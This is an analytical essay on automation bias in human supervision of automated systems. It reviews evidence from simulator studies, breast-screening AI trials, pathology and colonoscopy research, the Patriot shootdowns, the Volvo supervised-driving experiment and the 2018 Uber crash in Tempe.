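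To test this, Skitka took away the need to search. She asked 70 students to imagine that they are flying a twin-engine plane when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied between choices, as did whether the nearest airport was close by or far away.

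Participants showed no general preference for the computer over the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two further studies, about a car and a nuclear reactor, produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, since students who had both readings in front of them did not discount the gauges.

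In the aircraft study, the averages hide differences among the students, with one cluster leaning toward the computer and another toward the gauges. The task was also much easier than the judgments pilots make in a cockpit, because a student who reads that the computer is right 50% of the time and the gauges 80% only has to compare two numbers.

In the car and reactor studies, where one source indicated a problem and the other indicated that everything was fine, students also tended to follow whichever source called for action. In the reactor study, they leaned toward the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and about equally toward the gauges when the gauges pointed to one (−0.38). This preference for action was stronger when failing to act could release radioactivity. Eagerness to act may therefore explain some of the 3.92 commission errors in the first experiment,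 because the aid's wrong instructions there were always to press a button, while the gauges usually implied that students should do nothing or press a different one.

A competing explanation is that people trust automation too much. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin before they had seen either perform. Skitka's first experiment offers some support for this explanation. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility (0.66). Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44), although Skitka's text describes this last relationship backwards.

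But these students answered the questions after their flights, and someone who has just followed an aid for an hour may justify doing so by saying it helped. On average, the students also underestimated the aid's reliability, which fits poorly with excess trust as the explanation. Trust may help explain which students made the most errors, but not why nearly all of them made some.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey put more weight on attention. In their account, people with several tasks attend less to the automated one, and the habit strengthens as long as nothing goes wrong. Trust also plays a part, because too much of it leads people to withdraw their attention. If attention just moved to other work, Skitka's aided students should have been better at tracking the target with the joystick, but there was no significant difference. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review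 by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people with only one task, including doctors reading scans. Automation bias therefore doesn't require competing tasks, though they may make it worse.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came closest to observing what people do with the contrary evidence. They trained 88 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid offered a diagnosis, and the student could check it against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the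 student had seen.

Of the 88 students, 77 caught the error. Six of the 11 who followed the aid had not opened all the readings they needed. Another four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four recalled a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, but the actual flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

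Eleven people is a small sample, but an earlier experiment by the same team had a similar result. In that experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings first. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on the readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it had not slowed down. They seem to have kept checking out of routine, much like Bainbridge's operators who logged numbers without noticing what they were. This modifies the shortcut explanation, because some people do look at the information and save effort only on thinking about what they see.

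Students who had seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Of the 88 students, 44 saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and two of them followed its wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail did the same. In the longer sessions, students' trust recovered about 20 correct diagnoses after the early failure, but they still checked almost everything. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who saw an algorithm err were less willing to use it, but the students in Manzey and colleagues' study had to keep using the aid, and seeing it err early made them better at supervising it.

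### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx of Delft University of Technology think it matters morally whether a person looked at the evidence contradicting a system before following it. They call it weak automation bias when someone follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong automation bias when someone follows the system after attending to such evidence. Evidence counts as accessible only if a person with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. An operator who errs because of an impossible workload is not biased in either sense.

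By these definitions, six of Manzey's 11 students showed weak bias and one showed strong bias. The other four fit neither definition well. They opened the readings, so they did not neglect to check, but they cannot have deferred despite a contradiction they had not noticed. If their lapse is common, a record of which screens an overseer opened is weak evidence of whether the overseer knew that something was wrong.

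Strong bias looks rare in that experiment, but Jovchevski and colleagues have other evidence for it. In a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants used another player's record to judge how likely that player was to cooperate. Among those who judged it very unlikely, 6% of a control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect.

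Jovchevski and colleagues think weak bias can amount to negligence. They object to strong bias for different reasons, one of which is its effect on autonomy. Someone who is confident that an answer is wrong, but acts on it because the system produced it, is not acting on their own beliefs. They admit that this does not cover people who are unsure of themselves, who may sincerely believe that the system is more likely to be right. In those cases, the argument depends on whether trust responds to evidence. A person whose trust never falls, however often they give up a correct answer for a wrong one, is no longer really revising their beliefs.

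They also blame the surroundings. If a company requires employees to justify in writing every disagreement with the software, but no agreement, they may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. This seems the most useful part of the argument because it concerns something an employer can change.

The other argument is that overseers have a duty to judge. When a decision could kill someone or ruin a life, organisations keep a person involved to weigh the reasons for and against it in that particular case. An overseer who says "the evidence pointed the other way, but the system is usually right" has given a reason to trust the system but hasn't justified the decision itself. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a wrong decision made this way more troubling than the same decision made by a machine that was openly given the authority, because a person was supposed to judge the case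 and didn't.

### When the system is the better judge

An obvious reply is that deferring to a more reliable source is good judgement. Suppose an overseer working alone is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the system in 94%, and that their errors are unrelated. The two will disagree in about 24 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in about 19 of those. An overseer who always sticks to their own view will therefore be wrong in about four out of five disagreements. Someone who knows these figures and defers has reasoned soundly, and it is hard to see what autonomy they have lost.

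Jovchevski and colleagues accept some of this. They allow deference when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot check at all or within a reasonable time. But they deny that low confidence in oneself is enough to make deference rational. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The software rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the software's data under-represent such applicants, but defers because it has usually been right.

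The officer does seem biased, but the example works because the officer knows something about the software's weakness in this particular case. Without that knowledge, the officer is just an unsure person who disagrees with a better-informed source. Whether it is sensible to follow the software depends on how good the contrary evidence is. In Skitka's simulator the gauges were always right, so following the aid against them was never sensible, but an overseer's hunch is much weaker evidence than a gauge that is always right.

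Jovchevski and colleagues also rely too heavily on results. In one study they cite, pathologists dropped their own estimates in favour of an AI's 67 times, which improved the answer in 29 cases and made it worse in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias, yet the pathologists may have reasoned the same way all 67 times. The better evidence of over-reliance is that switching made the answer worse more often than it improved it.

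The duty to judge holds up better against the objection. Jovchevski and colleagues allow an overseer to follow the system after reflecting on the case, so their duty excludes only deference that replaces reflection. They suggest encouraging reflection with interfaces that interrupt people with questions, which they call reflection machines. If a system is so much better than its overseers that they should always defer to it, an organisation can reasonably let the system decide. But the organisation should then say so, and not tell the people affected that a human has considered their case.

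### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2004 paper by Cummings, treat the incidents as cases of automation bias.

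People can notice that a system is unreliable without having evidence that it is wrong about a particular target. Skitka's students could look at a gauge that showed what was actually happening. A Patriot crew that distrusted its displays had good reason to check them, but needed something to check them against, such as radio contact with the aircraft or another unit's radar.

It also needed time, and an operator who believes that a missile is approaching has to decide before it arrives. Elsewhere in their article, Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military during the Gaza war. In some cases, analysts reportedly approved them after only a few seconds' scrutiny. They argue that if the analysts could not reasonably have been expected to verify the targets in the time they had, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful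 use of the system and not to automation bias.

The same test should apply to the Patriot crews. If they had a working means of identification and enough time to use it, firing without using it was weak automation bias, and firing despite a contrary result was strong automation bias. If they had neither, the fault lay with whoever sent them into combat with a system they could not check. Jovchevski and colleagues mention the faulty displays in their summary of the shootdowns, but not how long the crews had or what else they could consult, so the summary does not establish that the crews were biased.

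The crews may also have had a reason to fire that had little to do with trusting a computer. In Skitka's reactor study, students preferred to act when doing nothing could be disastrous, whether the alarm came from the computer or the gauges. A Patriot crew that holds its fire against a real missile may die or let others die. Training crews to be more sceptical of their displays would probably help less than giving them a second way to identify an aircraft.

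## Breast screening with computer support

In European breast screening programmes, two people, usually radiologists, normally examine each woman's mammogram, because either of them may miss a cancer. The Patriot crews may have lacked this kind of second check. Like the faucet's designer, the people who designed these programmes expected human error, but they added a second reader instead of taking control away from the first.

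A mammogram is a set of breast X-rays, usually two views of each breast. In double reading, two readers look for signs such as a small mass, then either recall the woman for further tests or leave her until the next screening round. If they disagree, a pair of readers settles the case, which Swedish programmes call a consensus meeting and British ones call arbitration. According to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, double reading raises sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, by 5–15% compared with a single reader.

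Nearly all women who attend breast screening are healthy. In a recent Swedish trial, radiologists reading mammograms without software recalled 19 of every 1,000 women for further tests and found cancer in five. Doctors later diagnosed almost two more per 1,000 with interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds.

Reading every mammogram twice takes a lot of staff. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%. Software can mark suspicious spots on the image, give the whole mammogram a score, or decide how many people read it. Radiologists can check a mark or a score against the image. They have less chance to correct software that sends a mammogram to one reader instead of two, because no second reader sees it.

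### Older software that marked suspicious spots

Marking software, known as computer-aided detection, was common long before today's AI. Radiologists in the United States used it for more than 70% of screening exams, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*. But the article cites a 2015 evaluation of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found that the software did not improve the radiologists' performance.

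Large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) found that the software's marks reduced some readers' errors on some mammograms and increased other errors. They were especially interested in omission errors, where a reader misses a cancer that the software has not marked, and suggested three ways these could happen.

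The simplest possibility is that readers search less thoroughly. Readers may also treat a missing mark as evidence that a spot is harmless. The designers meant the marks only as reminders to look, and the instructions told readers who had already decided to recall a woman not to change their minds when no mark appeared. The last possibility is harder to detect. A reader working alone might recall a woman because of a moderately suspicious spot, to be safe. With the software, the same reader might wait to see whether a mark appears before deciding, and not recall her when it doesn't. This doesn't break the instructions, because the reader hadn't already decided to recall her.

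Alberdi and colleagues reject complacency as a general explanation, since the software affected even readers who said they mistrusted it. False marks could do harm even when nobody believes them, because radiologists like to work out why each mark is there, which takes time and attention they need for the rest of the image. Making the software more sensitive usually produces more false marks, so a change meant to catch more cancers could cause readers to miss some.

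### Deliberately wrong ratings

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists some wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

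| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

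The table compares mammograms that had right suggestions with those that had wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without AI. They would presumably have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway, and the right suggestions probably helped them with others. The gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points therefore overstate the harm from bad advice. A wrong rating is also less serious than a missed cancer, because moving a mammogram one step along the scale doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

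In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) gives further reasons not to apply these figures to a clinic. No patient depended on the answers, and a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so some of what Dratsch and colleagues measured may be ordinary deference to anyone who seems to know the answer.

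Other experiments have found smaller effects. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. Judging by these numbers, there were probably only three readers at each level of experience, so one stubborn or suggestible reader could have changed the result.

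### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI fails to mark a cancer, which leaves the radiologist no wrong rating to disagree with. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas and scored each one out of 100. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14.

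On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 mammograms with false marks, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly sent home) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

A general reluctance to recall anyone would explain both results. Simply following the marks would not, because the false ones should then have led to more recalls. The scores may have caused this reluctance, because a low number next to a mark can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read the mammogram without AI, but only two did when they used it. This resembles the raised threshold that Alberdi and colleagues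 described.

Every reader used the AI in the second round, so the results would look much the same if readers had become more reluctant to recall women for some reason other than the AI. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped to separate its effect from other changes between the rounds.

Taib's team also tracked the readers' eyes. On mammograms where the AI missed a cancer, the readers fixated on 0.44 points a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This small change seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it less suspicious, much as some of Manzey's students opened the right readings without taking them in.

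Experience did not fully protect readers from these errors. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse.

### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the cancers that radiologists found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers from the following two years.

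The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the AI's marks stayed hidden until they had read the images themselves. The AI also flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk. The radiologists were to recall the women with these mammograms unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

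| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers than those without it, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues had set out to check that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20%, and the result met that test because the upper end of the interval was below 20%.

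The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, so the higher sensitivity does not reflect a large fall in missed cancers. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the 76 extra cancers found with AI would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without it. Finding them early could save lives, but it could also lead to treatment that some women never needed.

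The types of cancer detected are fairly reassuring on this point. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, and detecting more of these would have added to unnecessary treatment. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the benefit to women's health remains uncertain.

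Results from routine screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a study of 463,094 women in Germany in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the introduction of AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the groups of women may explain some of the gains.

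### Why planted errors and real screening give different results

Researchers need many examples of bad advice to study its effects. In Taib's experiment, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. If readers' sensitivity drops 32 points on those 14, they miss between four and five more cancers, and their sensitivity on the other 26 would have to rise 17 points to make up for it.

In real screening, the same drop could matter much less. If 10,000 women attend, 79 have cancer (about the rate in the Swedish AI group) and the AI misses one cancer in five, it would miss about 16. Readers would then miss about five of those 16 that they would have found without AI. They could make up for this by finding 8 percentage points more of the other 63. With AI, the Swedish radiologists found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, after any such losses.

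The two studies also divided the work differently. Dratsch's radiologists received a complete answer and had to accept or reject it. The Swedish radiologists received a score and marks on the image, which they could check by looking at the marked spot. A second radiologist read the riskiest mammograms, and anyone could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting. Despite the instruction about extra-high-risk mammograms, the Swedish radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women.

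Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, and called the intended effect a "beneficial bias". Radiologists would be more suspicious of high-scoring mammograms, where cancer is more common, and raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring ones. This makes sense if the scores are accurate, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a high-risk group. The drawback is that a low-scoring mammogram that does show cancer goes to a single reader, who has been told not to expect any.

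The trial counted results across all the women, so it cannot show how often that reader missed a cancer because of the score. With AI, the radiologists found more invasive cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without AI), which is consistent with the concern. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI scores them too low. An earlier study doesn't support that idea, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

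A screening programme can therefore have automation bias and still find more cancers than before. Skitka's students likewise made new errors because of their aid but scored higher overall. A hospital that wants to reduce the remaining errors still needs experiments like Taib's, because an increase in cancers found doesn't show which ones its readers are missing.

### Overruling good advice

Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. Warren and colleagues used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres to simulate a screening programme in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. They used records from the following 39 months to identify which women were later diagnosed with cancer. Pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrated cases where needed, following their usual process.

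Before arbitration, either the AI or the first human reader had flagged 32% of the women with interval cancers and 34% of those whose cancer was found at the next screening round. After arbitration, only 9% and 8% of these women were still to be recalled. The pairs had overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, including 80 whose cancers the original screening had not found.

Many of the overruled recalls were poor advice, so overruling them was not necessarily algorithm aversion. In 84 of the 93 cases, experts had recorded where the cancer was, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who examined the marked spot and found nothing was right about that spot. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. These cases are the best evidence of under-reliance, although a cancer that experts can locate afterwards may have looked harmless at the time.

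Older mammograms probably contributed, since a spot that has looked the same for years is usually less worrying than a new one. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images for comparison, and the readers said these changed their decision in about two-thirds of those cases.

The readers' caution also prevented many false alarms. In the programme with AI, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. It also missed about 117 cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged. Few programmes would recall all these women, because doing so would mean about 33 false alarms for each additional cancer found, compared with four to five per cancer under ordinary double reading.

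The readers were therefore right to reject most of the recalls, but they could not reliably identify the ones worth keeping. The final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance. (Both figures are low because they count cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.) The AI could detect more cancers than this result suggests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in a larger set of NHS mammograms, the AI alone caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, though the AI's specificity was slightly lower.

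Warren and colleagues suggest making the AI easier to explain, so that readers can see why it flagged a woman for recall. A better explanation would help most with the 24 women whose cancers the AI had marked precisely. For the 36 with marks in the wrong place, it might only make readers more confident in rejecting the recall.

### Pathologists under time pressure

Radiologists often work fast, and time pressure could make people defer more. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, they had a time limit for half the images.

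The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert changed a correct first estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

The 7% may include some changes that had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same thing twice, two weeks apart, rarely give exactly the same answer. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often correct estimates turn into wrong ones anyway.

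Rosbach's team also examined anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has seen. A common measure of how far advice moves someone is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own, and that it counted more under time pressure.

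They interpret this as anchoring, but also note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when advice is well intentioned and independent. Since the AI improved the experts' accuracy, much of this movement was probably sensible. The stronger effect under time pressure can be sensible too, because a rushed estimate deserves less confidence than a careful one. It becomes a problem when the AI is badly wrong and the expert has no time to notice, which would explain why the errors were larger but no more common.

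Experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A hospital that asks its doctors how sure they are of an AI-assisted result may therefore be measuring their trust in the AI.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer used. The main medical evidence for this so far is the tumour detection study that Bengio and colleagues cite, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It examined doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

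Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks these growths in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń's team compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues give it as 6%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in practice.

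Every centre in the comparison introduced AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They did not adjust for workload, and tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. The second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger.

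If the AI did cause the fall, a change in attention seems a more plausible reason than lost skill. The doctors were doing almost half their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. But someone used to seeing a marker around each growth may search less actively on days when no markers appear. That habit might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

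The growths the doctors missed may also have been mostly less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, was almost the same before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study was too small to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

The result also matters for how researchers measure the benefits of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI makes doctors less careful when they work without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both ways will exaggerate the benefit, because the comparison group gets worse care than it would have before the doctors used AI. The Swedish mammography trial has the same weakness, because its 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before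 each session to decide which. Nothing in the trial suggests that their standard reading got worse, but comparing their detection rate in standard reading with their rate before the trial would be a useful check.

Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured how well doctors perform without AI after they have been using it.

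## Driver assistance, which assumes that the driver is watching

A driver whose car is steering itself towards an obstacle may have two or three seconds to notice and take over, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark can look at the image again.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 driver assistance system. The car steers, keeps its speed and brakes for traffic, while the driver must watch the road and step in at once when the car makes a mistake. The car may give no warning. For example, it can't warn the driver about an object in the lane that its sensors don't recognise.

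Driver assistance presumes that the driver will take responsibility for catching whatever the car misses. But the car has taken over the steering and braking that used to keep the driver alert, much as automation took over the tasks that kept operators alert in the control rooms Bainbridge described.

### The Volvo experiment

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested how well people do this job. On a track near Gothenburg, 106 Volvo employees who didn't work on automated driving supervised a self-steering car for half an hour. The car followed another one at up to 70 km/h and drove almost faultlessly. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

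The researchers gave 30 of the drivers only brief instructions to supervise, and for this group the car braked by itself. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 of them for more than eight. One looked at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked, though the drivers had only about a second to do so.

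For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual that stressed that they were responsible for the car's safety. The other 60 had taken a half-hour class, usually some days earlier, which taught them that the car would not detect objects on the road. All 76 got reminders on the dashboard if they looked away too long, and half of those who took the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

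Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. The class made no clear difference. Of the 60 drivers who took it, 16 crashed, compared with five of the 16 who had only read the manual. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference either. Among those who took the class, nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 people further in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and reported that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act. One driver was about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene.

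### Looking at the road without acting

The reminders did keep people's eyes on the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received reminders looked ahead 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% for those who didn't.

Victor and colleagues describe all 21 drivers who crashed as having their eyes on the object, which slightly oversimplifies what happened. About six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the object. Looking away probably left some of them too little time to react. But about 15 of the 21 looked ahead for the whole five seconds and still hit the object. Divided attention is a poor explanation for their crashes, since they had nothing else to do.

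Some of Manzey's students had looked at the right readings without registering them, whereas many of the Volvo drivers registered the obstacle but misjudged whose job it was to avoid it. The drivers had just spent half an hour watching the car handle everything, and that experience seems to have influenced them more than the class.

The drivers' ratings fit this account. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.24 out of 7, compared with 3.84 for the others. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and those who hit the bag may have reported high trust because it seemed the most respectable explanation for the crash.

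Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for the 16 drivers who had only read the manual, and six of them did nothing. Manzey's students supervised their aid better after seeing it fail, but this early failure did not keep five of the 16 drivers from later hitting the bag. The drift may have led passive drivers to expect the car to correct its own mistakes, because it returned to its lane after 8 to 18 seconds if nobody steered.

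The 28% comes from a controlled test and doesn't estimate what would happen on a motorway. There was no other traffic, two test leaders sat in the car, and some drivers said that hitting the object in the test probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The experiment also had no group that drove manually, so it can't show how many people would have hit the object without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared the two and found that drivers responded to hazards significantly later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was steering than when they were.

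### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the car to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. The system was still in development, so an operator sat behind the wheel with the same task as a driver using Autopilot.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

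| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
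| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held off braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took over | Turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

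Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the car waited while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no signal that it was waiting. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the car would slow gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The operator therefore had to notice the danger without help while the car waited.

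The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

### What Uber had removed

The test car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, the car's emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But the British safety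 organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

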